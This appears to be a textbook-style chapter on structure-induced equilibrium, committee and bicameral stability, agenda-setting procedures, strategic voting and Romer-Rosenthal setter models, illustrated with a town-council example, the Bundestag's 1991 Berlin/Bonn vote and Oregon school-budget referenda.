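Shepsle's 1979 model adds three things to the spatial model of voting: a committee system that divides the members into smaller groups, a jurisdictional arrangement that assigns each issue to a committee, and an amendment control rule that limits how the full body may change a committee's proposals. The terms come from legislatures, but Shepsle meant the model to cover many kinds of organizations.

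A decision goes through these steps:

1. The group starts from a status quo, which has a position on every issue.
2. A committee may propose a change, but only on the issues in its jurisdiction.
3. The full body may amend the proposal within limits. Under a *germaneness* rule, amendments must concern the same issues as the proposal. A stricter rule bans amendments, which leaves the body to take the proposal or leave it.
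4. The full body votes between the proposal, as amended, and the status quo.

A policy is a structure-induced equilibrium if no proposal that can get through these steps would replace it.

Suppose that each jurisdiction contains just one issue and that amendments must be germane. Each vote then compares policies that differ on only one issue. Members with Euclidean preferences have single-peaked preferences on each issue, so Black's median voter theorem applies to every vote. If the number of members is odd and the policy on every issue is at the median of the members' ideal points, no permitted proposal can win. An equilibrium therefore exists for any arrangement of ideal points and any number of issues, although a core almost never does.

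With Euclidean preferences, the order in which members vote on the issues does not affect the result, because a member's favorite roads budget is the same whatever the schools budget is. Such preferences are called *separable*. If a member wanted a new school only where there was a road to it, that member's preferences would not be separable, and the result could depend on which issue came first.

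### Who defines the issues

The three-member town council, with ideal points at A(0, 0), B(4, 0) and C(0, 4), could vote on the roads and schools budgets separately. It could instead vote on the total change in spending and the difference between the two changes, which together determine both budgets.

| Member | Roads | Schools | Total | Roads minus schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
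| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Separate votes on roads and schools give A's ideal point, (0, 0), as before. B and C prefer (2, 2), but nobody may propose it because it changes both budgets at once. Votes on the total of the two budgets and the difference between them give a total of 4 and a difference of 0, which is (2, 2), the midpoint between B's and C's ideal points. This result is just as stable under its own rules. A and B both prefer (2, 0), but nobody may propose it because it changes both the total and the difference.

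The members, their preferences and the use of majority voting are the same in both cases, so the rules create the stability, and whoever defines the issues selects the stable point.

Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, worked out how much this power can affect the outcome. In one of their examples, a university department is hiring. It could settle the new colleague's seniority first and then choose between theorists and empiricists, or it could vote first on political ideology and then on whether to prefer big questions or applied problems. If these are two ways of describing the same differences between candidates, switching between them rotates the axes, and the median positions on the new axes may correspond to a different candidate.

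They also found a limit on how far the outcome can be from the center of the yolk. When the issues are at right angles to each other, the outcome is the point where the median lines for the issues cross. Every median line meets the yolk, so none is more than the yolk's radius, r, from its center. By Pythagoras's theorem, the crossing point is therefore at most √2 × r from the center with two issues, and at most √m × r with m issues. For the council, the limit is about 1.66, and (0, 0) is exactly at the limit. Rotating the axes through every possible angle gives only the points on two arcs that run from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

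If the yolk is small, nobody can gain much by redefining the issues, and if there is a core, deciding one issue at a time leads to it however the issues are defined. Feld and Grofman count this in favor of the procedure. They add that when there is no core, the procedure makes it likely that nobody will notice that a majority would prefer a different outcome.

The US Congress made a change of this kind in 1974. It had been voting on spending requests one at a time, and it began to vote on total spending first. Many people expected smaller deficits. In the council, however, voting on the total first raises spending by 4 million dollars, because B and C both want to spend that much more, though on different things. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) compares the two procedures in general and finds mixed effects on the size of the budget.

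They mainly ask whether redefining the issues can make voters better off on the whole. They measure a voter's loss by the squared distance between the outcome and the voter's ideal point. The council's total loss is 32 at (0, 0) and 24 at (2, 2), and the lowest possible total is 21.3, at the average of the three ideal points. They prove that in very large electorates, some redefinition nearly always does better than voting on the original issues if voters' positions on one issue are statistically independent of their positions on the other. They also point out that an agenda setter could choose the issues out of self-interest. A would oppose the switch to totals and differences.

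### Gatekeepers and second chambers

In many legislatures a committee can also decline to propose anything. Suppose that B alone makes up the roads committee and that the roads budget is already 3 million above the level A and C want. If B sends the council any proposal about roads, A and C will amend it to cut the budget to their level. B wants a budget 4 million above that level and prefers the current budget to the cut, so B proposes nothing. Any budget between 0 and 8 million above that level would survive for the same reason. Gatekeeping can protect a policy even on a single issue with a clear majority winner.

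That assumes the full body can't get around the committee. Shepsle and Weingast argue in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that in Congress it often can. Members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition and can amend what a committee proposes. Shepsle and Weingast attribute committees' power to a later stage. The House and the Senate must pass identical texts, and when their versions of a complicated bill differ, a conference committee writes a compromise. Its members come mostly from the committees that handled the bill, and each chamber then votes on the compromise without amending it. A committee that loses on the floor therefore gets another chance to block or rewrite the bill.

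Two chambers can create stability even without committees. Suppose a budget must pass both the council and a second chamber whose members have ideal points at D(10, 10), E(6, 10) and F(10, 6). Neither chamber has a core by itself, but together they have a line of stable policies from (2, 2) to (8, 8). If a policy lies above the diagonal through those points, A, B, D and F prefer the nearest point on the diagonal, and they are a majority in each chamber. If it lies below, A, C, D and E do. Once policy is on the line, no change attracts two members of each chamber.

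The second chamber makes decisions more stable here because its members have different ideal points from A, B and C. If their ideal points were the same, the same majorities could form in both chambers, and the cycles would return. This stability can also leave the two chambers stuck at (8, 8) even though all three council members would prefer (2, 2).

### Riker's objection

Rules can stabilize outcomes only while the rules themselves last. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) agreed that political scientists should study institutions, but he described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants." People who keep losing under a rule have a reason to challenge it. If the group chooses its rules by majority vote and members judge rules by their outcomes, the instability of preferences should make the rules unstable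 too. Fiorina and Shepsle listed other ways for losers to upset an equilibrium, including moving the decision to another body and leaving the group.

Feld and Grofman noticed that the indeterminacy can come back under their own procedure if the group can choose how to define the issues. This table gives the council's outcome for four positions of the axes and each member's distance from that outcome. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the total and the difference, while rotating them by 30° or 75° replaces the simple total with one that gives more weight to roads or to schools.

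| Rotation | Outcome | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 2.00 | 2.48 | 3.46 |
| 45° | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 75° | (0.27, 1) | 1.04 | 3.86 | 3.01 |

If the members foresee these outcomes and vote on the definitions, the original issues lose to each of the other three definitions, because B and C gain from any change. Those three form a cycle. A and B prefer 30° to 45°, B and C prefer 45° to 75°, and A and C prefer 75° to 30°.

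One reply is that changing rules takes time and effort. Suppose members therefore support a change only if it brings the outcome more than 0.4 closer to their ideal point. B and C would still drop the original issues, since (2, 2) is 1.17 closer to each of them. But the council would then stop, because no other definition would bring the outcome more than about 0.36 closer to each of two members. This modest threshold is enough to end the cycle, though it wouldn't be if the members disagreed more widely.

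Uncertainty is probably a bigger obstacle. A bill changes one policy, whereas a change in procedure affects every later vote, on subjects nobody can foresee. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, argues that this makes legislators cautious. Even if they know most of them would gain from a new rule, they may reject it because they don't know who would lose.

The US Senate filibuster is a current example. Ending debate on most bills takes three-fifths of all senators, so a minority can block a bill that a majority supports. In August 2026 President Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish this requirement and pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Some senators responded by putting their positions in writing. By December the Democrats were preparing to take control of the Senate, and they too were divided over the filibuster (Greene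 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). If the Republicans had abolished it in August, they would have given up their main means of blocking bills months before they needed it.

The Democrats also have less to gain from filibuster reform now. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists five approaches to reform, but Trump could veto the bills a reformed Senate passed, so even a sweeping change might have little effect until 2029.

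A supermajority requirement also protects some rules. In the Senate, ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of those voting. A majority can weaken this protection, because it can decide how to interpret the rules. In 1975 Senator James Pearson moved to end debate on a filibuster reform by simple majority. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected that the rules did not allow this, and a majority voted to set his objection aside. The Senate then reached a compromise that lowered the requirement for ordinary bills to three-fifths but kept two-thirds for changes to the rules.

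The House went further in 1890. Democrats were blocking business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, which left the chamber without the quorum it needed to act. Speaker Thomas Reed had the doors locked and told the clerk to count the silent members as present. No written rule allowed this, but a majority of the members counted as present supported him. The House added the practice to its rules two weeks later.

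Shepsle concludes from such cases that rules bind a self-governing group only as long as enough members find them worth following: "what humans devise, they can revise." This concedes much of Riker's point, but a rule can still last a long time if members expect each other to follow it and would do badly by breaking it alone. Ordeshook similarly argues in *Constitutional stability* that constitutions coordinate people's behavior and can be self-enforcing.

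### Do the rules follow the majority?

If institutions are congealed tastes, rules should change when the majority's preferences do. This has happened many times in the House. Drutman notes that liberals pushed through rules that favored them after gaining seats in 1948 and 1964, and that conservatives undermined those changes after gaining seats in 1950 and 1966. In 1909, 1923 and 1931, progressive insurgents held the balance of power and used it to demand more access to the floor.

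Examples like these may not be representative. Schickler, in *Institutional Change in the House of Representatives, 1867–1998*, therefore tried to identify every rule change in that period that was meant to strengthen or weaken the majority party's control of the agenda. The ideological balance among all members explained these changes better than the idea that the majority party acts as a cartel. When the median member moved closer to the majority party, the House tended to give that party more control.

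In *Toward a Theory of Legislative Rules Changes*, Cox and McCubbins had disputed an earlier version of this argument by Schickler and Andrew Rich, and defended the importance of the majority party. The two sides disagree about whose preferences matter most, but in both accounts the rules depend on what some group of members wants.

This evidence supports only part of Riker's objection, because the rules changed after elections had changed the membership. In a cycle like the council's, the same members, with the same preferences, would replace one rule after another, and none of these studies shows that happening. Rules seem to change after large shifts in preferences but survive the ordinary disagreements that, according to the theorems, should be enough to overturn them.

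A count of formal rule changes would also miss informal changes that matter. King (1994) studied House Commerce Committee hearings from 1947 to 1990 and found that committee jurisdictions change continually and in small steps, largely through decisions about which committee receives a new bill.

### Other explanations for stability

Tullock thought that vote trading could explain stability, but trades are hard to enforce. Suppose the council votes on roads first and then on schools. B and C could agree to support 2 million more for each, which would take the council from (0, 0) to (2, 2) even though it votes on one issue at a time. But once the roads money has passed, B has no reason to keep the bargain. B can join A in voting down the schools money, which leaves the council at (2, 0), a worse result for C than making no deal. Shepsle and Weingast raised this problem in 1981 and argued that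 vote trading could not answer Tullock's question without a way to enforce the trades.

A party can make such an agreement hold, since members who expect to work together for years have more to lose by cheating. If B and C belong to the same disciplined party, they can hold the council at (2, 2) however the issues are defined. This stability lasts only as long as the party does, because A can always offer B a better deal at (2, 0).

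Legislators may disagree about fewer things than the list of issues suggests. Feld and Grofman say that one or two underlying dimensions usually account for almost all of the differences in people's preferences. If there is only one dimension, the median is stable and the group doesn't need committees or jurisdictions to keep its decisions there. If there are two, it may need them, unless the yolk is small.

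These explanations are hard to separate in a real legislature, which has committees, parties and a main left–right division all at once. The laboratory committees that Fiorina and Plott studied had no jurisdictions or parties, and their choices still clustered near the middle. So restrictive rules can't fully explain stability, though they may matter more in a legislature, where someone who strongly wants a different result can keep making new proposals.

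## The order of votes and strategic voting

Whoever sets the order of the votes may be able to decide the winner, even when nobody can add an option. That person's influence depends on the voting procedure and on whether the voters think ahead.

### Two procedures

Most legislatures use one of two procedures. Under the *amendment procedure*, members vote between the first two options on the agenda, then between the winner and the third option, and so on. Under the *successive procedure*, they vote on one option at a time until a majority accepts one. If they reject every option but the last, the last one wins.

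In a survey of parliaments that the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch published in 2000, reproduced in Kleiner and Moldovanu's *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and Finland used the amendment procedure. The European Parliament and 19 other national parliaments, including those of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, used the successive procedure. The split is partly an accident. According to Moldovanu's *Abstimmungen im Bundestag und in der Weimarer Republik* (2019), the Comte de Mirabeau drew on Jeremy Bentham's rules for the English parliament when he codified a procedure for the French revolutionary assembly, and translation errors account for the difference between the two procedures.

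*Sincere voting* under the amendment procedure means voting for the option one prefers of the two on the ballot. Its meaning is less obvious under the successive procedure, because a voter who rejects an option doesn't yet know what will replace it. Moldovanu defines a sincere voter as one who accepts an option only if they prefer it to all the others still available.

With sincere voters, a Condorcet winner always wins under the amendment procedure, because it beats every alternative it is paired with, but it can lose under the successive procedure. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, C beats both A and B, but only 18 people rank it first. If C is voted on first, sincere voters reject it by 42 to 18. If A and B are voted on first, they reject both, and C wins.

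### Looking ahead

*Sophisticated voting* means choosing each vote by looking ahead to the final outcome it would lead to. The four-option profile shows how much difference this can make. In that profile, a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a.

Suppose the group uses the amendment procedure with the order b, c, a, d. Sincere voters choose b over c, then a over b, then d over a. They end up with d, although they all prefer c.

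Sophisticated voters reason backward from the last vote, where nobody can gain by voting for the option they like less. In that vote, b or c would beat d but a would lose to it, so voting for a in the second vote is in effect voting for d.

| Vote | Sincere voters choose | Sophisticated voters see a choice between | They choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: b or c | b | b and c | b |
| Second: b or a | a | b and d | b |
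| Third: the winner or d | d | b and d | b |

Voter 3, who ranks the options a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, changes the outcome by voting against a, their own favorite, in the second vote. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer b to d. Voter 1 ranks b last and would have done better if everyone had voted sincerely.

Swapping the first two options on the agenda doesn't change the result, so four options have 12 distinct orders. Four of these orders show the range of results.

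| Order | Sincere voters end at | Sophisticated voters end at |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a, d | d | b |
| b, c, d, a | a | c |
| c, d, a, b | b | a |
| a, c, b, d | b | b |

Sophisticated voters choose b under six of the 12 orders and a and c under three each. No order leads them to d.

### What an agenda setter can get

Robin Farquharson began the study of sophisticated voting in his 1969 book *Theory of Voting*, and McKelvey and Richard Niemi developed the backward method in 1978. The method works because voters have no reason to misrepresent their preferences in the last vote. Once they can predict its result, the vote before it becomes a choice between two known outcomes, and so on back to the first vote. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) shows that the method gives a single outcome for any sequence of two-way votes, whatever number of votes a side needs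 to win, if no voter is indifferent between two options and a fixed rule settles ties.

In 1977 Nicholas Miller showed that, under majority voting, sophisticated voters choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, whatever the order of the votes. Otherwise they choose an alternative in the top cycle.

Shepsle and Weingast published a shortcut in 1984 for finding the sophisticated outcome under the amendment procedure. It goes through the agenda from the last option to the first, keeping each option that beats all those already kept. The last one kept is the sophisticated outcome. With the order b, c, d, a, we keep a, then d, then c. We drop b because a beats it, so c wins.

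The last option on the agenda can therefore win only if it is the Condorcet winner, because otherwise we keep the first option we come to that beats it. This makes the last position the worst one when voters are sophisticated, although a late position is an advantage when they are sincere, since the option then meets fewer rivals.

The shortcut also leads to Banks's 1985 theorem that, under the amendment procedure, a setter facing sophisticated voters can obtain exactly the outcomes in the Banks set. An option is in this set if it beats every other option in some group that has no cycles and can't be enlarged without creating one.

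1. The options we keep form a group without a cycle, with the winner on top. Every option we drop loses to something we have kept, so none of them can go on top of the group. If we enlarge the group as far as possible without creating a cycle, the winner therefore stays on top.
2. Conversely, take any group without a cycle that nobody can enlarge without creating one. Put it at the end of the agenda, with its top option earliest and its bottom option last. The shortcut keeps the whole group. It then drops everything else, since an option that beat the whole group could have joined it. The top option wins.

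In the four-option profile, the Banks set is a, b and c, so thinking ahead protects the voters from d, but the setter can still bring about any of the other three.

The same reasoning weakens McKelvey's picture of a setter who can lead a group to any policy. Feld and colleagues describe another result of Shepsle and Weingast's, that if the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance, sophisticated voters will never end up at a policy that the status quo covers. The five votes would then not get the town council from (1, 1) to (3, 11), because all three members prefer (1, 1), so it covers (3, 11).

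### The successive procedure is easier to manipulate

Sophisticated voters are less safe under the successive procedure. In the four-option profile with the order d, a, b, c, the voters will choose b over c if they have rejected d and a. Knowing this, a majority will accept a if d is rejected, because a beats b. Voters 1 and 2 foresee this and accept d at the first vote, because they prefer it to a. Both would rather have c, but rejecting d would lead to a.

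Sincere voters would have avoided d here. None of them likes d best, so they would have rejected it, then rejected a and chosen b. But sincere voting can still lead to d under this procedure. With the order c, b, a, d, sincere voters reject c and b because neither has a majority of first choices, and then choose d over a, whereas sophisticated voters choose b.

To solve the successive procedure backward, we compare the last two options, then compare the winner with the option before them, and continue to the front of the list. Sincere voters make the same comparisons under the amendment procedure when the options are taken in reverse order. The order therefore affects the outcome exactly as much with sophisticated voters under the successive procedure as with sincere voters under the amendment procedure. Miller showed that a setter facing sophisticated voters under the successive procedure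 can get any option in the top cycle, which here contains all four options.

Barberà and Gerber extend the comparison to rules that require more or less than a simple majority. With a suitable order of votes, the successive procedure can produce any outcome that the amendment procedure can, but the reverse is not always true. The agenda setter cannot manipulate either procedure when one option beats every other and none beats it. This condition is easiest to meet under simple majority rule. But when the order does matter under simple majority rule, no single threshold always leaves the setter with the fewest choices, and sometimes a threshold below half leaves the fewest.

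Their comparison covers only changes in the order. *No Way Out* (2025) studies another danger, capture by special interests, in a class of procedures that includes both of these and issue-by-issue voting.

Bredereck, Chen and colleagues found in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that, under either procedure, a computer can quickly work out an order of votes that produces the setter's preferred result, if one exists. In their experiments with real-world preference data, usually no such order existed. This fits the evidence that cycles are rare in elections, though legislatures may differ.

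### Leaving the moderate option until last

The theory so far assumes that voters know each other's preferences. Kleiner and Moldovanu ask what happens when they don't. Suppose three members are choosing between a low, a middle and a high budget, with these preferences:

- Member L: low ≻ middle ≻ high
- Member M: middle ≻ high ≻ low
- Member H: high ≻ middle ≻ low

The middle budget is the Condorcet winner. It wins under sincere voting if the members vote first between low and middle, and then between the winner of that vote and high. But H can do better by voting for low in the first round, because low then beats middle and loses to high. L could prevent this by voting for middle, but only if L anticipated H's vote. Kleiner and Moldovanu show that when members are uncertain, H's strategy can succeed and the Condorcet winner can lose.

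If the first vote is between low and high, with middle entering last, H has nothing to gain by voting for low, because middle will beat either budget in the second round.

They prove a general version for options on a line with single-peaked preferences. If each vote divides the remaining options into two sets without gaps, and the majority needed to move further in one direction never gets smaller, nobody can gain by voting insincerely when everyone else votes sincerely, whatever voters believe about each other. Under simple majority rule, sincere voting elects the Condorcet winner. In the successive procedure, the condition about gaps means that each vote is on an option at either end of those remaining, with the moderate options left until last.

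Many parliaments already follow the advice to vote on the most extreme option first. In Rasch's survey, 15 of the 20 bodies that used the successive procedure did so. Moldovanu traces the custom to Bavarian courts, where judges who disagreed about a prison sentence voted on the longest term first. The US Congress does the opposite when the status quo is at one end of the range of options, because the status quo always enters the last vote.

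The options on some issues can't be arranged along a single line. In 1992 the German parliament had eight bills on abortion, some of which differed on points that had little to do with the main conflict over women's rights and unborn life. Kleiner and Moldovanu (2021), in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, extend their result to options arranged on a tree, where lines can branch but not form loops. A voter's preferences must be single-peaked along every path through the tree. Cycles are then possible, but Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that there is still a Condorcet winner. Sincere voting selects that winner if each vote splits the tree into two connected parts.

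### Berlin or Bonn

On June 20, 1991, the German parliament, the Bundestag, departed from the extremes-first custom in one of its most important votes. Germany had reunified, Berlin was its capital again, and members had to decide whether parliament and government should leave Bonn. There were five motions. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), the official record of the sitting, gives the order that the Council of Elders, a group of experienced members chaired by the parliament's president, had agreed on:

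1. A compromise that would move parliament to Berlin and keep the government in Bonn.
2. A motion against separating parliament and government.
3. Three motions on one ballot, with a runoff if none got a majority. One kept both institutions in Bonn, another moved them to Berlin over several years, and the third moved them to Berlin at once.

The compromise lost by 489 votes to 147, with 18 abstentions, according to Blätter, a German political monthly. The Bundestag then rejected the second motion too, so it had refused both to separate the two institutions and to rule out separating them. The sponsor of the third Berlin motion withdrew it. The gradual move to Berlin then beat Bonn by 338 votes to 320, according to the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2016).

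Kleiner and Moldovanu call Bonn the likely Condorcet winner. That is hard to reconcile with Bonn's loss in the last vote, when only two options were left and members had no strategic reason to vote for the one they liked less.

The compromise is a better candidate. Suppose its 147 supporters liked it best and everyone else ranked it second, between Bonn and Berlin. If at least ten of the 147 went on to vote for Berlin, then at most 328 of the 658 members who chose a city in the final vote liked Berlin best. The compromise would have beaten Berlin by at least 330 to 328 and Bonn by at least 338 to 320. If the Bundestag had voted on Berlin and Bonn first, sincere members would have rejected both, leaving the compromise.

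This argument's weak point is its assumption about second choices. Some members thought that a parliament in one city could not properly control a government in another, and they may well have ranked the compromise last. If enough of them did, Berlin was the Condorcet winner and the order of votes did no harm. The votes can't settle this, since a sincere vote against the compromise shows only that a member preferred another option.

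Franz Pappi in 1992 and Wolfgang Leininger in a 1993 article, "The Fatal Vote", tried to reconstruct the full rankings. According to Kleiner and Moldovanu, both assumed sincere voting and then simulated the decision under other procedures. Unless the reconstructed second choices are right, such a simulation cannot show that the result depended on the procedure. The order plausibly mattered in 1991, but nobody can be sure.

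### Do people look ahead?

Michael Levine and Charles Plott studied the order of votes more directly in the 1970s, when their large flying club met to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. They helped design the agenda so that the club would choose the kind of fleet they preferred, and it did. One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so they followed it with laboratory experiments. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of those circumstances was.

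One limit on agenda control is that people can learn to vote strategically. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave committees a fixed series of two-way votes. People voted sincerely at first, but strategic voting became more common with experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences encouraged it more than publishing how many voters had each set of preferences. People seem to have learned more from watching an agenda play out than from having the information needed to predict the result.

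That is a problem for a group like the flying club, which buys a fleet only once in many years. But several systematic studies cited by Kleiner and Moldovanu found little strategic voting even among legislators, who should be much better at looking ahead because they vote all the time, have staff to count votes and often know where their colleagues stand. In *Insincere voting under the successive procedure*, Rasch looked for cases of successful strategic voting in a national assembly that consistently used that procedure and found very few.

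Members may appear to vote sincerely for several reasons. Party discipline may prevent them from choosing their own tactics, and a member who votes tactically against a popular bill has to explain it to constituents. Rasch suggests that politicians may act strategically earlier, when they design the agenda. Kleiner and Moldovanu add that if an agenda runs from the extremes to the middle, sincere and strategic voters cast the same votes, so a record of sincere voting doesn't show that members failed to think ahead. In each case they review where researchers did find manipulation, the agenda did not meet their conditions.

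This last explanation is convincing for parliaments that vote on the extremes first, as long as the options lie on a line or a tree. It can't explain sincere voting in a cycle, where no order makes sincere and strategic voting coincide for every voter. There is little evidence about how people vote in that case, because researchers who infer preferences from votes usually have to assume that the votes were sincere.

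Strategic voting therefore does not reliably protect a group from its agenda setter. It rules out the worst results under the amendment procedure, but only if voters know enough about each other, and it can produce those results under the successive procedure.

Uncertainty about whether people will vote sincerely or strategically may be a better protection against agenda control. Suppose voter 1 sets the agenda for the four-option profile and wants c. Under the amendment procedure, three of the 12 orders produce c if voters are sincere, but all three produce b, voter 1's least preferred option, if voters are sophisticated. Another three produce c if voters are sophisticated but a if they are sincere, so no order produces c in both cases. Voter 2, who wants b, can get it in both cases with the order a, c, b, d.

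## The power to decide what is put to a vote

A person who writes the proposals can stop a Condorcet winner by leaving it off the ballot, even when there is no majority cycle. Controlling only the order of votes isn't enough to do this under the amendment procedure.

An agenda setter may have up to four powers. She can block a vote, which keeps the status quo, as a committee does when it declines to send a bill to the floor. She can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the voters may accept or reject but not amend. She can make several proposals in sequence, choosing each one after seeing how the last vote went. She may also be able to set the *fallback*, the outcome if the voters reject her proposals. The fallback is often existing policy, but it can be something almost nobody wants, as when a school budget expires and the schools close.

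### One offer on a single issue

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and proposes one figure to the voters.

Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is $5 million, the superintendent wants $10 million, and the fallback is $2 million. Each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. If the superintendent proposes $8 million, the halfway point between that and the fallback is $5 million. Voters with ideals above $5 million prefer the proposal, those with ideals below it prefer the fallback, and the median voter is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, so the proposal passes. Any larger proposal would fail because the median voter would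 prefer the fallback.

In general, if the median is m and the fallback q is below it, the largest budget that can pass is 2m − q.

| Fallback | Budgets that could replace it | Result if the superintendent wants 10 | Distance from the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Up to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | Up to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | None | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | From 3 up to 7 | 7, by proposing nothing | 2 |

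A budget of 5 is the Condorcet winner in every row, but it wins only when it is already the fallback. When the fallback is below the median, a lower one gives the superintendent more power, because voters lose more by rejecting the proposal.

Voters can therefore gain by letting an official spend some money without asking them. Raising the fallback from 2 million to 4 million gives the superintendent 2 million more without a vote, but it cuts the final budget from 8 million to 6 million. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill then before the US Congress, which would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the bill could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. If Congress would never let a program's budget fall to zero, an agency could use the threat of zero to win approval for a larger budget.

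They also describe a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one even though all of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

### School budgets in Oregon

School districts in Oregon provided a test. A district could raise a certain amount without a vote but needed a referendum to spend more. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to current spending. In many districts it was zero.

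Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14% higher than districts with a fallback just above it. The 14% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

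Another of their estimates fits the simple model less well. Among districts above the threshold, those with higher fallbacks proposed higher budgets, other things being equal, but the model predicts lower ones. Ladha and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes ambiguous when setters don't know who will turn out to vote. That may be right, but then only the jump at the threshold supports the model. The data show that the threat of closing schools was effective, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of smaller differences in the fallback.

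The threat also depended on what voters believed. Voters seem to have overlooked almost all of their districts' state aid, which averaged about $229 per student. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold.

Districts could hold more than one referendum a year, and 42 of the 111 lost their first, though all 42 eventually won. After the first defeat, 16 of them put the same budget to the voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Daniel Rubinfeld studied a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second attempt after more women with school-age children turned out. A first defeat may have made the threat of closure more believable.

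Oregon later changed the fallback. According to Education Week (1989), 100 of the state's 303 districts had no up-to-date tax base and had to ask their voters for money every year, and several had closed schools after losing these votes. Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures* records that voters approved a "safety net" in May 1987 by 56% to 44%. The measure let a district that lost its referendum keep collecting the previous year's levy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) counted 37 districts using the safety net by mid-September.

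In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net made it much harder for setters to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison, because the rules changed for districts that had already been voting under the old fallback.

District size also seems to matter. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more spending than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York districts and found that the large ones behaved like budget maximizers, while spending in the small ones was closer to what the median voter wanted.

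### Proposing in real time

Extra offers wouldn't help the superintendent on a single issue if everyone knows the voters' preferences. Once the budget is 8, no majority will raise it further. With several issues, or a majority cycle, a setter may be able to keep gaining from further offers.

Shepsle and Weingast showed that sophisticated voters never end up at an option the status quo covers, assuming the agenda is announced in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, one setter makes all the proposals over a fixed number of rounds. She chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and the policy that wins the last vote takes effect. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't commit to later proposals.

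A choice is *manipulable* if, for every policy except the agenda setter's favorite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. In that case, she gets her favorite policy from any starting point, given enough rounds of voting.

The example is the familiar four-option profile with different letters: a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a. The setter is not one of the three voters, and she ranks the options d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. The status quo is c, and her favorite, d, is the only option that every voter ranks below it. The choice is manipulable because she and a majority of voters prefer b to c, a to b, and d to a.

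With three rounds, she proposes b, then a, then d.

| Round | In force | Proposal | Final outcome if it passes | Final outcome if it fails | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | b | d | a | Voters 1 and 2 |
| 2 | b | a | d | a | Voters 1 and 2 |
| 3 | a | d | d | a | Voters 1 and 2 |

These outcomes can be worked out backward from the last round, when she proposes her favorite among the options that beat whatever is in force: b against c, a against b, or d against a. With two rounds left and c in force, she can get a by proposing b, because passing b would lead to a and rejecting it would lead to b. With two rounds left and b in force, she can get d in the same way. In the first round, then, passing b leads to d and rejecting it leads to a.

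Voters 1 and 2 prefer d to a, so they vote for b, although voter 1 ranks b last. Everyone prefers c to d, but no vote lets them choose between those two outcomes. If c survived to the last round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with b.

If she had announced the same three proposals in advance, the voters would have known that d was coming last and would lose to b or c, so they would have stopped at b. The best outcome she can get from an announced agenda is a, by proposing a first and b second. When she proposes in real time, she introduces d only when a is in force, and she proposes b if the voters try to keep c.

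The general proof repeats this reasoning. With one round she gets her favorite improvement on the status quo, and each extra round gives her one more improvement. If there are n options and no ties, n − 1 rounds are enough for her to reach her favorite option. If the choice isn't manipulable, she may get stuck at a policy that no majority will replace with one she prefers. An agenda announced in advance can then serve her better, because it commits her to proposals she wouldn't choose to make when the time came.

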